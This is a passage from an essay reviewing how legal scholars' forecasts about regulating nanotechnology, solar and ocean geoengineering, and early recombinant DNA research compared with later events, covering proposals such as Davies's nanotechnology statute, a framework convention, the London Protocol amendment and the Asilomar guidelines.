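In both articles Reynolds predicted that, if research kept up its pace, nanotechnology would reach the market faster than biotechnology had. Biotechnology had taken about a decade to get from the first spliced genes to insulin from engineered bacteria, which American regulators approved in 1982. Reynolds defined nanotechnology as building things one atom or molecule at a time, and by that definition the forecast failed, because forty years after Drexler's book nobody sells an assembler. The forecast looks better under a broader definition that includes products such as stain-resistant trousers. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that assemblers could never work, partly because atoms would stick to the arms meant to place them, though Drexler disputed this.

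His advice on timing was much better. In 2001 he called it "certainly too early for legislation" and thought society had some years, or perhaps a couple of decades, before the matter became urgent. A statute on self-replicating machines would have had nothing to regulate, and it would not have addressed the nanoparticles in sunscreen. The Foresight Guidelines came closest to later concerns in a passage warning that diamond-like products might not break down in the environment. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained in 2007 that speculation about remote technologies distracted people from nearer problems, which in this case were the problems with nanoparticles.

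### Davies's case for a new statute

Shrinking a particle puts a larger share of its atoms on the surface, where they can react with whatever is around them. Raj Bawa, in the same issue of The SciTech Lawyer as Bowman, gives the example of silver, which is unreactive in bulk but kills microbes as nanoparticles. Regulators usually measure a pollutant by weight, but the harm from a nanomaterial may depend more on its surface area.

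J. Clarence Davies, a former official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), examined the problem in 2006, when nanotechnology already had several hundred commercial uses. He had written the original version of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main US chemicals law. In *Managing the Effects of Nanotechnology*, he explains that he first assumed no new statute was needed, but changed his mind as he studied the existing ones. He found a "Catch 22" in the chemicals law. When the EPA had too little information to judge a new chemical, it usually had to show that the chemical might be dangerous before restricting it, but it had too little information to show that.

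Most of the weaknesses he identified were real, as later events showed:

| Davies's concern in 2006 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The EPA can rarely demand safety data on a new chemical | Since 2016 it can order tests more easily, and it must rule on each new chemical before production starts |
| The EPA must choose the "least burdensome" restriction, and lost a court case over asbestos after ten years of analysis | Congress dropped that requirement in 2016, and the EPA banned the last type of asbestos in use in 2024 |
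| Cosmetics companies need not register or report injuries, and officials cannot recall a product | A 2022 law requires registration and reports of serious injuries, and allows recalls |
| The workplace safety agency has too few staff and resources | Its legal limit for titanium dioxide dust is still 15 milligrams per cubic metre, 50 times what government scientists recommend for the finest particles |
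| Companies with risky products will not join a voluntary reporting scheme | About 30 companies joined the EPA's scheme in its first year, and the agency estimated that it had missed about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale |

Davies proposed to make manufacturers show that their products were safe. Before selling a product that contained a nanomaterial, a company would send the EPA a "sustainability plan". This would include test results, an analysis of the product's life from factory to disposal, proposed labels and restrictions, and an explanation of why any remaining risk was acceptable, for example because the product would replace something more dangerous. The EPA could approve, change or refuse the plan, and the company would have to report any harm discovered later.

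He would have excluded products already on the market and those that other laws covered well, such as drugs and pesticides. He also thought officials might have to exempt 80 or 90% of nanotechnology products to keep the work manageable. This was a weakness in the plan, because officials would have needed good safety data to decide what to exempt, and he proposed the statute mainly because such data were lacking.

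Davies admitted that passing any new regulatory law was close to impossible in the politics of the time, but he called repairs to the general laws "inconceivable" and thought a statute on nanotechnology would be easier to pass. Congress instead amended the chemicals law ten years after his report and the cosmetics law six years after that, and it never passed a general statute to regulate nanotechnology. Its 2003 nanotechnology act was mainly about research, for which it authorised nearly $3.7 billion.

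### A treaty to be filled in later

Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester, three law professors at Arizona State University, wanted governments to sign a treaty on nanotechnology first and work out most of the rules later. *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, which first appeared in December 2006, took the idea from environmental law. In a framework convention, states agree on aims, set up regular meetings and perhaps a scientific committee, and decide how they will add rules, but accept few duties at the start. They adopt protocols with firmer duties as the evidence improves. States signed such a convention on the ozone layer in 1985, when some still doubted the need to act, and added the Montreal Protocol two years later.

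The professors thought this approach suited nanotechnology because officials knew too little to set ordinary limits on exposure or emissions. They argued that early agreement would also avoid trade disputes like those that differing national rules on genetically modified food had caused. They thought agreement should be easier than on climate change, since there were few established industries to disrupt and no past emissions to argue over. They expected incidents that would "almost certainly" require an official response, and warned that governments would have no time to build institutions once a crisis had started.

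They insisted on a treaty between governments because they distrusted private regulators. Their example was ICANN, the private body that oversees internet domain names, and they suggested that an intergovernmental institution might soon largely replace it. Instead, in 2016 the US government gave up its oversight of ICANN, which remained private.

Critics mostly liked the idea of a convention but doubted that governments would agree to one. Rejeski (2008), in *Comment on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, pointed out that 25 countries and the European Union had begun talks on responsible nanotechnology in June 2004 but had not produced even a binding code of conduct four years later. Governments saw themselves as racing to develop the technology. Rejeski, who ran the Washington project that published Davies's report, thought a treaty might result from a deal between Europe and the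 United States, pressure from companies that wanted uniform rules, or a series of accidents. He suggested that otherwise lawyers might do better to move on to synthetic biology.

Lynn Bergeson, a lawyer who advised chemical companies, wrote in *Regulation, Governance, and Nanotechnology* that the real question might be when to pursue the convention. The environmentalist Brent Blackwelder wanted a moratorium first. Vincent Johnson, another law professor, preferred to start with codes of conduct and voluntary reporting that states could later turn into binding law.

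Nobody tried the proposed convention, so the claim about its regime cannot yet be tested. Governments did take something like Johnson's first step in 2013, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommended that its members apply their existing chemicals rules to nanomaterials, with changes where necessary.

The accidents have been few and hard to interpret. In 2006 dozens of Germans reported breathing problems after using a new bathroom cleaner called "Magic Nano", and campaigners demanded a worldwide moratorium. The German government announced that the cleaner contained no nanotechnology. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* (2009), observe that public concern quickly faded, although the injuries were the same. In 2009 Chinese doctors described seven women with severe lung damage, two of whom died, who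 had worked with a paste containing nanoparticles in a badly ventilated workshop. Other scientists doubted that nanoparticles, rather than fumes, were the cause.

By then the three professors were warning against rules that singled out nanotechnology, because a product made with it might be as safe as the one it replaced, or safer. They also thought companies would avoid the technology if it always brought extra regulation. They suggested that any special law should expire on a set date or require regular reviews. Their call for a nanotechnology treaty was slightly inconsistent with this warning, but a treaty with almost no duties would have discriminated against nanotechnology much less than Davies's statute.

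### How governments used the laws they had

In *Transnational Models for Regulation of Nanotechnology* (2006), Marchant and Sylvester doubted a popular forecast that spending on nanotechnology would exceed $1 trillion by 2015, but they had "complete confidence" that the technology would be "subject to a host of regulations". They were right about both. Estimates of the market vary with what people count, but one that Bowman cites put it at just over $90 billion by 2021. Governments did regulate nanotechnology, mostly by adding to older laws.

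In the United States, the EPA decided in January 2008 that a nanoscale version of a chemical already on its list would generally count as the same chemical and need no new review. Rejeski called this a missed opportunity. Later that year the agency said carbon nanotubes were different from graphite, although both are carbon, so companies might have to notify it before making them. Davies had argued for this distinction. By 2017 the EPA had reviewed more than 160 notices for new nanomaterials, and it often limited their uses or required protective equipment.

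In January 2017 the EPA issued a rule to collect information about existing chemicals made in nanoscale forms, and it took effect that August. Companies that had made or processed such materials in the previous three years had a year to report how much they made, what it was for, how workers might be exposed and any safety data they already had. Companies that started later had to report 135 days before they began. But each company generally had to report a material only once, and the rule did not require new tests. It also exempted most companies with annual sales below $11 million, although Davies had named small firms among those most likely to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

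Pesticide law gave officials more power, because it already required approval before sale. In 2011 the EPA conditionally approved a nanosilver treatment that stops bacteria from growing on textiles. Two years later a federal appeals court struck down part of the approval, because the EPA had calculated a safety margin of 1,000 for toddlers, and by its own rule a margin of 1,000 or less was a cause for concern.

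European legislators were more willing to mention nanomaterials explicitly in their rules. Since July 2013, cosmetics companies in the European Union have had to print "nano" in brackets after the name of any ingredient that is a nanomaterial, and in most cases must notify the European Commission six months before selling the product. Since January 2020, companies that register a chemical under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, have had to describe each of its nanoscale forms and give safety information on them.

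Regulating nanomaterials requires a definition of them. The European Commission recommended one in 2011 and revised it in 2022. Broadly, a material qualifies if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Reynolds had warned that lawmakers would struggle to define nanotechnology without covering too much or too little, and this definition has done both. When France set up a national register, companies declared about 500,000 tonnes of nanomaterials in the first year, but most of it was carbon black and silica, which tyre makers had been using for decades. Yet the definition generally leaves out the white pigment titanium dioxide, which has caused the longest dispute.

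### Toxicology and the titanium dioxide disputes

Davies had worried about nanoparticles entering the body through the lungs and the skin. Toxicologists have found much more reason to worry about the lungs than the skin. In 2008 researchers injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Within a week, long nanotubes had caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos, while short, tangled ones had not. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic in 2014 and found too little evidence to classify the rest. US government scientists recommend that workers breathe no more than one microgram of nanotubes per cubic metre of air. They also treat smaller particles of the same chemical as more dangerous. In 2011 they recommended a limit of 2.4 milligrams per cubic metre for fine particles of titanium dioxide but only 0.3 for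 the smallest ones.

The results for skin were more reassuring. Australian researchers had 20 volunteers wear sunscreen with specially labelled zinc oxide for five days at the beach. The labelled zinc that reached their blood amounted to about a thousandth of the zinc already there, and the researchers could not tell whether any of it was still in particle form.

Titanium dioxide also whitens sweets, sauces and icing. Dunkin' Donuts agreed to remove it from its powdered sugar in 2015 after a shareholder campaign, although US rules allowed it. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could not rule out that the pigment damages DNA, and so could not set a safe dose. The EU banned it from food the following year. According to the authority, fewer than half of the pigment's particles are nanoscale, so it usually falls outside the EU's definition of a nanomaterial. The ban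 did not depend on that definition, because ordinary food law requires additives to be safe whatever the size of their particles.

Other experts drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. A committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency reviewed the pigment in 2023 and saw no need for a limit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows foods to contain up to 1% of it by weight. Campaigners petitioned the FDA in 2023 to ban the pigment, and the agency had still not decided at the start of 2026.

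In a separate European dispute, the Commission classified certain titanium dioxide powders in 2019 as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. Manufacturers and other companies sued, and an EU court annulled the classification in 2022. The Commission's scientific advisers had relied on a rat experiment, but they did not allow for the lower density of clumped particles when calculating how full the rats' lungs were. The EU's highest court upheld the annulment in August 2025.

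### Mark Lemley and the patent thicket

Some lawyers feared that patents would slow the technology's development. In *Patenting Nanotechnology*, Lemley (2005) argued that nanotechnology differed from computing and most other new fields of the previous century because inventors were patenting its basic building blocks from the start. A single patent might also matter in several industries, and universities, which license inventions but do not sell products, owned many of the basic patents. A company might therefore need permission from many owners before it could sell a product, which lawyers call a patent thicket.

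There was some evidence for this. UPI (2005) reported that the United States had issued 3,818 nanotechnology patents by late March of that year, with another 1,777 applications pending. The firm Lux Research reviewed 1,084 patents on the field's main building blocks and, according to Semiconductor Digest (2005), found overlapping claims throughout, especially for quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow in different colours depending on their size. But a Lux vice-president told UPI that it was "actually incorrect" to believe that everything about carbon nanotubes was already patented.

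*Comments on Lemley's Patenting Nanotechnology* (2005) also objected to Lemley's history, pointing out that the Wright brothers had patented the control of aircraft and Bell Labs had patented the transistor. Lemley's published article allowed for such cases, noting that government regulation had sometimes opened basic patents to everyone.

Expensive patent lawsuits did follow. In 2008 a jury awarded the drug company Elan $55 million over a cancer drug made of nanoparticles. In 2023 Samsung paid $150 million to settle a case brought by Nanoco, a small British company, over quantum dots. Samsung had been selling quantum-dot televisions for years by then, so the patents affected who made money from the technology but did not keep it off the market. Some of the early patents have also expired, including IBM's patent on single-walled carbon nanotubes in 2013.

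*Are confusing patents the same as no patents* (2010) discusses a more hopeful version of Lemley's argument, that patents tied up in disputes may have little more effect than no patents at all. Researchers did not simply ignore patents, though: 64% of the nanotechnology researchers in a survey published by the law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette in 2012 said they had read them. Lemley had concluded only that nanotechnology patents needed watching, and the general blockage that others feared has not appeared. Some blockage may have gone unseen, however, because a company that drops a product for fear of being sued leaves no court record.

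### Did existing law cope?

Reynolds had expected existing laws to be mostly sufficient. He told the journalist Michael Becker that people are always tempted to demand "all new laws" for a new technology, and Becker reported that much of the existing law would probably need only minor tinkering. There is a good case that this was right. American and European officials have restricted particular nanomaterials under laws on chemicals, pesticides and food, and no disaster has occurred that a special statute would clearly have prevented. Bergeson and Carla Hutton, in the 2019 issue of The SciTech Lawyer, thought companies were closer than ever to knowing what the rules required.

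Bawa was much less satisfied, complaining in the same issue that hundreds of products containing silver, titanium dioxide and carbon nanoparticles were reaching shops "without adequate safety testing, labeling, or regulatory review". The law had also changed since Davies criticised it, because Congress had repaired some of its worst faults. Existing law worked best where companies already needed approval before selling a product, as with pesticides and food additives. It was weakest in workplaces, where the legal limit for titanium dioxide still does not depend on particle size.

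The claim that existing law would cope has therefore partly held for nanomaterials, and can't yet be tested for assemblers. The conclusion about nanomaterials could still change. Asbestos cancers typically appear 20 to 50 years after a person breathes in the fibres. If any nanotubes act the same way, people who handled them without protection in 2006 may not fall ill until the 2030s or later.

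## How well did lawyers foresee the politics of geoengineering?

Lawyers were writing about deliberate changes to the atmosphere long before they considered cooling the whole planet. In November 1946 Vincent Schaefer, a researcher at General Electric, scattered dry ice from an aeroplane into a cloud over Massachusetts, and snow fell from it. Two years later the *Stanford Law Review* published "Who Owns the Clouds?". If a farmer pays a pilot to seed a cloud, a rancher downwind may believe he has lost rain that would have reached him. Lawyers tried applying the rules for rivers, wild animals and the space above a house, but none fitted well because a cloud changes shape, moves on and may be gone in an hour.

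Few of these disputes reached a court. In 1950 New York City hired a rainmaker to relieve a water shortage, and the owners of a resort in the Catskill Mountains sued because they expected the rain to keep guests away. The judge ruled for the city, holding that the resort had no property rights in the clouds and that millions of people needed the water. Later in the decade, Texas courts stopped a company from seeding clouds over ranchers' land to protect other people's crops from hail. Winning damages was harder, because plaintiffs had to show that the rain would not have fallen anyway. Victims of a flood that devastated Yuba City, California, in December 1955 sued a power company that had been seeding clouds in the mountains, but they lost.

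By the late 1970s more than half of US states had statutes on weather modification, many of which required rainmakers to get a licence. Since 1971 a federal law has also required them to report their projects to the Department of Commerce. Federal spending on weather modification research fell from about $20 million a year in the late 1970s to under $500,000 by the early 2000s, and in 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, still found no convincing proof that cloud seeding worked. Experiments in Idaho in 2017 did show that seeding can produce some extra snow, and several western states pay for it. But nobody can produce rain on demand, so the prediction behind these laws, that weather modification would become a working technology, has only partly come true.

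The American military also tried to change the weather. From 1967 to 1972 its aircraft seeded clouds over South-East Asia to prolong the monsoon and turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud. After the press exposed the operation, the United States and the Soviet Union drafted a treaty against such warfare, the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which opened for signature in 1977. Legal Planet's *Solar Geoengineering and International Law* (2018) explains that the treaty bans military or other hostile uses of environmental modification. A government that sprayed particles to save its own harvests and accidentally weakened a neighbour's monsoon would not break it. No party has ever made a formal complaint under ENMOD, so, like other untested regimes, it is hard to judge.

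### What the climate lawyers expected

Bodansky's *May we engineer the climate?* (1996) was one of the earliest legal assessments of geoengineering. He concluded that international law did not specifically limit what states could do. He thought other countries would probably demand a say in any concrete proposal, and that it would be difficult to set up an international procedure for deciding.

Jay Michaelson went further in 1998 and argued for geoengineering in an article subtitled "A Climate Change Manhattan Project". He expected some of the world's most powerful companies to block cuts in greenhouse gases because they would bear the costs, and he wanted a large research programme on a fallback. Michaelson (2010), in *Geoengineering and Climate Management*, found his case stronger and called geoengineering inevitable, because politicians in a crisis would choose the cheapest option that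 might work. He expected American conservatives to like it because it would let factories keep running and would not require regulating ordinary people. He called it "a Tea Partier's green dream". He also proposed renaming it "climate management", but few people adopted the name.

In his 2008 article *On the Regulation of Geoengineering*, David Victor argued that one country, or a few, could engineer the climate without anyone else's cooperation. He also imagined a rich individual, "Greenfinger", doing it alone. He thought treaties would do little to stop them, since a state can stay out of a treaty it finds inconvenient. A taboo would be worse, in his view, because it would hold back the most responsible researchers and leave the technology to people who ignore taboos. Victor wanted open research first, including trials, and expected workable norms to grow out of it.

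A group of British academics, including the lawyer Catherine Redgwell, wrote the Oxford Principles in 2009. The five principles apply to anyone who works on geoengineering. Under them, regulators should treat geoengineering as a public good, the public should take part in decisions, researchers should publish their results, independent experts should assess the effects, and rules should be in place before anyone deploys the technology. A parliamentary committee endorsed the principles in 2010.

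| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| International law does not specifically stop a state from engineering the climate (Bodansky) | Held |
| Other countries will demand a say in any concrete plan (Bodansky) | Held for ocean trials, not yet testable for solar deployment |
| Meaningful cuts in greenhouse gases will not come soon (Michaelson) | Held |
| American conservatives will support geoengineering (Michaelson) | Partly held |
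| States can already stop a rogue operator with existing law (Michaelson) | Failed |
| Governments will end up using it, because it is the cheapest option (Michaelson) | Not yet testable |
| One country or one rich person could do it alone (Victor) | Not yet testable |
| A taboo would mostly hold back responsible researchers (Victor) | Partly held |
| Rules made before deployment will keep it under public control (Oxford Principles) | Not yet testable |

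Michaelson's most pessimistic forecast was his most accurate. By his figure, the air held about 385 parts per million of carbon dioxide when he wrote his second article, and it now holds more than 420. He later thought he had been too optimistic in 1998, when he supposed that misinformation campaigns would end once people could see the glaciers melting.

### Iron in the ocean

Ocean fertilisation was the first climate scheme discussed in law reviews to be tried at sea. A ship's crew scatters iron in water that lacks it, plankton bloom and take up carbon dioxide, and some of the carbon sinks when they die. Lawyers usually discuss this kind of geoengineering, which removes carbon, together with the kind that reduces incoming sunlight. One law journal published "Can Algae Save Civilization?" as early as 1995.

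In 2007 Planktos, an American company led by the entrepreneur Russ George, announced that it would spread iron in the Pacific near the Galápagos Islands, hoping to sell carbon credits for the result. Members of the London Convention and the London Protocol, two treaties against dumping waste at sea, objected. Planktos gave up early the next year, saying it could not raise the money. In 2008 the treaty members resolved that they should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research, and in 2010 they adopted a procedure for deciding what qualifies, according to *Marine geoengineering*, a guide from the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency.

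Also in 2010, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which include nearly every country but not the United States, asked governments to hold off on climate geoengineering, except for small studies, until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. Campaigners call this decision a de facto moratorium, though it is not legally binding.

Michaelson concluded from the Planktos affair that states were "already quite capable" of stopping unwanted experiments. He knew the treaty decisions from around 2010 were not binding, but thought they gave governments enough of a pretext to act. George soon proved him wrong. In July 2012 a company that George was advising, with money from the Haida village of Old Massett, put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off British Columbia. The villagers hoped to bring back their salmon. Most of the world heard about it in October,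 and by the time Canadian officials searched the company's offices in 2013, the iron had dispersed. The Canadian government had failed to stop the ship in time even though Canada already belonged to the London Protocol, so the problem was not a lack of treaties.

The members responded in October 2013 with an amendment to the London Protocol that would make the restriction legally binding. It lists techniques that governments would have to prohibit or allow only under a permit, and so far ocean fertilisation is the only one listed. Two thirds of the members have to accept an amendment before it takes effect. The University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol To The Convention* gives this rule for an earlier amendment to the same treaty. The IMO counted 55 members in 2024, so the 2013 amendment needs 37 acceptances. It has nine, from Australia and eight European countries.

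The amendment is therefore still not in force in 2026, thirteen years after the members adopted it. Until it is, the resolutions of 2008 and 2010 still apply, as IMO explains, but they are soft law. According to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, the members drew up a plan in 2025 to win more acceptances and noted that private companies were among those starting new projects at sea. They are also discussing whether anyone may make money from an experiment. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal Policy* (2026) proposes a new authority under the law of the sea to fill the gaps.

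Bodansky (2018), in *Solar Geoengineering and International Law*, described the London treaties as covering carbon removal but not solar geoengineering. That is now partly out of date, because the members are drafting a framework for assessing schemes to make the sea surface or the low clouds over it more reflective. The treaties, which states wrote to keep waste out of the ocean, may end up governing some forms of solar geoengineering.

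### The trials that stopped

Britain was the first country to try out the Oxford Principles. In 2010, its research councils commissioned a project called SPICE to study the release of particles into the stratosphere. Lin (2016) uses SPICE and the Haida case to illustrate the worries that field research raises. The scientists planned to spray water from a balloon at the top of a one-kilometre hose, which could not have affected the climate. Campaigners still objected, and people connected with the project turned out to have applied for a patent on related technology. The team cancelled the flight in 2012.

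Scientists on Harvard University's more ambitious SCoPEx project wanted to release up to about two kilograms of chalk dust from a balloon 20 kilometres up and measure how the particles behaved. They planned a first flight in northern Sweden for June 2021 to test the equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, complained that nobody had consulted them. An independent committee advised Harvard to postpone the flight until it had consulted them, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024. A few months later, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington team from spraying sea salt off the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, although the city's consultants had found no measurable health risk.

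Public objections, or the scientists' wish to avoid them, stopped these trials, rather than any treaty. This fits Victor's argument, because the people who backed down had asked for permission.

Victor's claim has only partly held, because responsible research has slowed a good deal but has not stopped. In May 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including several small outdoor experiments with published assessments and an oversight committee.

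### Greenfinger runs short of money

Make Sunsets, a tiny American company, consulted hardly anybody about its launches. In 2022 one of its founders released two balloons from Mexico carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide and no tracking instruments. The company now launches larger balloons from the United States and sells "cooling credits". It files reports with the Department of Commerce under the 1971 law on weather modification, which Congress wrote for rainmakers. In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its launches.

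The balloons make no detectable difference to the climate. Each carries a kilogram or two of gas, whereas the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the Earth by about half a degree, released about 15 million tonnes. The business isn't thriving either. According to the headline of *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026), the company has 13 months of cash.

Doing it properly would take far more. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a modest programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year for the first fifteen years, plus the cost of designing a new aircraft. No existing aircraft can carry a heavy load high enough. A billionaire could pay for a year or two, but he would also need runways, fuel, thousands of flights a year and a government willing to allow it, and he could not hide the flights.

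Scholars still disagree about who could carry out geoengineering, and the question can't be settled until someone tries. Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, think it is within the means of many states and even some private actors, and that international law would only weakly restrain them. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. The second view looks more plausible for a lone individual than for a large state, which already has runways and would not need to hide.

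Stardust, a company with Israeli founders, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as its customers (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). It fits neither Victor's rogue billionaire nor his lone state. Michaelson did anticipate this arrangement in 1998, when he listed among geoengineering's attractions that a government could subcontract the work to private firms.

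A company like this fits poorly with the Oxford Principles. They allow private firms to take part if the work is regulated in the public interest, but so far no regulator has that job. Investors need the company to keep secrets and make sales, while the principles ask for open publication and public consent. Other parts of the field are also fairly closed. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a closed meeting of researchers, advocates and funders that November. Such a meeting does not breach a rule about publishing results, but it does little to involve the public.

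### Mexico and the chemtrail bans

In January 2023, after the press reported the Make Sunsets balloon launches, Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments in the country, citing the 2010 biodiversity decision. That decision is not binding, but it had some effect once a national government chose to rely on it, although this happened only after the launches.

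The American bans have a different origin. Tennessee passed one in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Many of their supporters believe in "chemtrails", the theory that the white trails behind airliners are chemicals the government is secretly spraying on people. (The trails are mostly ice, which forms when water vapour from the engines freezes.) Tennessee's bill stated that the federal government might be experimenting with such spraying. In Florida, releasing substances to change the weather, the temperature or the intensity of sunlight is now a crime punishable by up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The state must let residents report suspected cases, and public airports must report any aircraft carrying equipment for the purpose. The ban replaced a 1950s law that licensed weather modification.

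These bans fit poorly with Michaelson's forecast about conservatives. He expected the opposition to come from environmentalists, who would dislike the technology for letting polluters off, and the American right to welcome it for the same reason. The think tanks and newspaper columnists he quoted in 2010 did welcome it, but Republican legislators passed the bans, and members of Congress proposed a national one in 2025.

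Michaelson may yet prove half right. *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (Hiar, 2026) reported in July that a former Trump adviser was arguing for research, partly because it might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline, which is almost exactly the reasoning Michaelson had predicted. Two months later, *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) quoted Cynthia Scharf, a former United Nations official, as saying that the conversation among policymakers was changing, mostly in private. Some mainstream environmental groups now also call openly for more research, which Michaelson had hoped for but hardly expected.

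Some states may also return to older methods. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026), Alaskans are turning away from a ban and towards permits, in a western tradition more than fifty years old. That description fits the cloud-seeding laws. If Alaska adopts permits, it will be regulating geoengineering on the model of statutes written for cloud seeding, a technology that never lived up to its promise.

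### A non-use agreement or governed research?

In January 2022 a group of academics launched a campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, and several hundred others have signed its open letter. They want governments to promise not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or deploy it. They argue that nobody can know the effects on rainfall and harvests well enough in advance, and that the hope of a cheap fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They also argue that no existing institution could control the planet's temperature fairly, and that poor countries would have little say in a decision that might shift their monsoons.

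Stopping would also be a problem, because the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two and have to be replaced. Michaelson cites a 2007 modelling study by Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira in which the world warmed as much as twenty times faster after an abrupt halt than it was warming at the time of the study. A war or a financial collapse could cause such a halt. Michaelson replied that nuclear plants also need constant care, and that there would be a few years to restart solar geoengineering, while there might be only minutes to fix a reactor. His reply holds only if whoever restarts it has the aircraft and everyone else's agreement.

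Those who favour governed research accept most of these dangers but see them as reasons to do the research. A government facing repeated failed harvests might start spraying even if a treaty forbade it, and they want it to know beforehand what the particles do to the ozone layer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) argues against state and federal bans on research and calls for institutions that will publish bad results as well as good ones. Michaelson thought nearly every objection to the technology was an argument for studying it.

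That is a bit too convenient, because research also creates experts, companies and budgets with an interest in going further. Stardust's investors, for example, put in $75 million in the hope that the idea would work. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, warns that states and firms increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage while the rules lag behind. The campaign's supporters can also point out that Victor's argument about taboos doesn't quite apply to their proposal. The pressure that ended SCoPEx worked on a university that cared about its reputation, whereas a legal ban on patents and outdoor releases would bind companies too, at least in countries that enforced it.

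Much therefore depends on what states would sign. So far they have not agreed even on a study. Switzerland asked the United Nations Environment Assembly for an international assessment in 2019 and for an expert group in 2024, but withdrew both proposals when other countries could not agree. In his 2018 workshop slides, Bodansky thought states would accept a forum for discussion and probably some shared research, but were unlikely to let an international body authorise or forbid deployment, or to agree on who pays for harm. Victims would have the same difficulty proving causation as the people of Yuba City, but on a global scale.

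His view is a problem for both camps. If states will not hand over the decision, there would be no legitimate way to use what the researchers learn. And the countries most able to deploy have the least reason to join a non-use treaty. Bodansky found one existing body with relevant power to make binding decisions, the United Nations Security Council. It could act if solar geoengineering threatened international peace, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto any attempt to restrain them.

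## Did advance rules on human genetic engineering hold?

In 1974 a group of American biologists published a letter in scientific journals asking other scientists to put off certain gene-splicing experiments. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues did so. Lawmakers later wrote rules on human cloning, changing the DNA of future children and genetic discrimination, in each case before the practice was common or even possible.

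If the feared event never happens after an advance rule is made, the rule may have prevented it. But the science may also have been harder or safer than people thought, or hardly anyone may have wanted to do it.

### Asilomar and the gene-splicing guidelines

To splice genes, a biologist cuts a piece out of one organism's DNA, joins it to other DNA and puts the result into a bacterium, which copies the combined DNA as it multiplies. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to do this with SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells in a dish cancerous, and *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in human intestines. Microbiologists urged him to stop, and he called off the experiment early in 1972, according to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010).

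By 1973 scientists were discussing eleven possible hazards. For example, spliced bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance, or make an animal protein that provoked the human immune system into attacking the body. Many of the researchers had trained as biochemists and did not know the routine precautions for handling germs. But at a meeting that year, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety measures would use up grants and delay the fight against cancer, and that scientists who believed in that fight should accept some risk (quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

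The letter of July 1974 had no legal force, but people took it seriously. Britain's Medical Research Council essentially banned the experiments it listed. One company that sold DNA-cutting enzymes told customers in an enclosed notice not to use them for those experiments.

In February 1975, 153 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They included 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Some of the scientists did not want to call any experiment hazardous, in case the temporary halt became permanent. Others thought governments would ban the whole field if scientists looked careless. Berg later recalled that the argument turned when somebody suggested grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out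 four grades:

| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally swap genes | No sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Putting unexamined DNA from mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory |
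| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to an antibiotic | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air |

Scientists were to put off a few experiments altogether, such as copying the genes for toxins or the DNA of very dangerous germs. The conference described its gradings as interim. It expected the precautions to be strictest at the start and wanted yearly meetings to revise them.

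In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines that bound the scientists it funded. It soon loosened them. In early 1978, virologists from the United States and six European countries met at Ascot in England and concluded that copying a virus's DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so. The NIH adopted most of their advice that December. It also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts. In a later European experiment, no combination of spliced DNA containing a mouse virus was as infectious as the virus's DNA alone. By the early 1980s the NIH had exempted some kinds of experiment and handed much of the administration to local bodies, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*.

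Meanwhile, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg put up a special building for risky gene splicing while the danger was already shrinking. The building had a planned cost of about 5 million marks and was finished in November 1977. Three years later, nobody had asked to work there at the highest level of containment, though the building was otherwise crowded.

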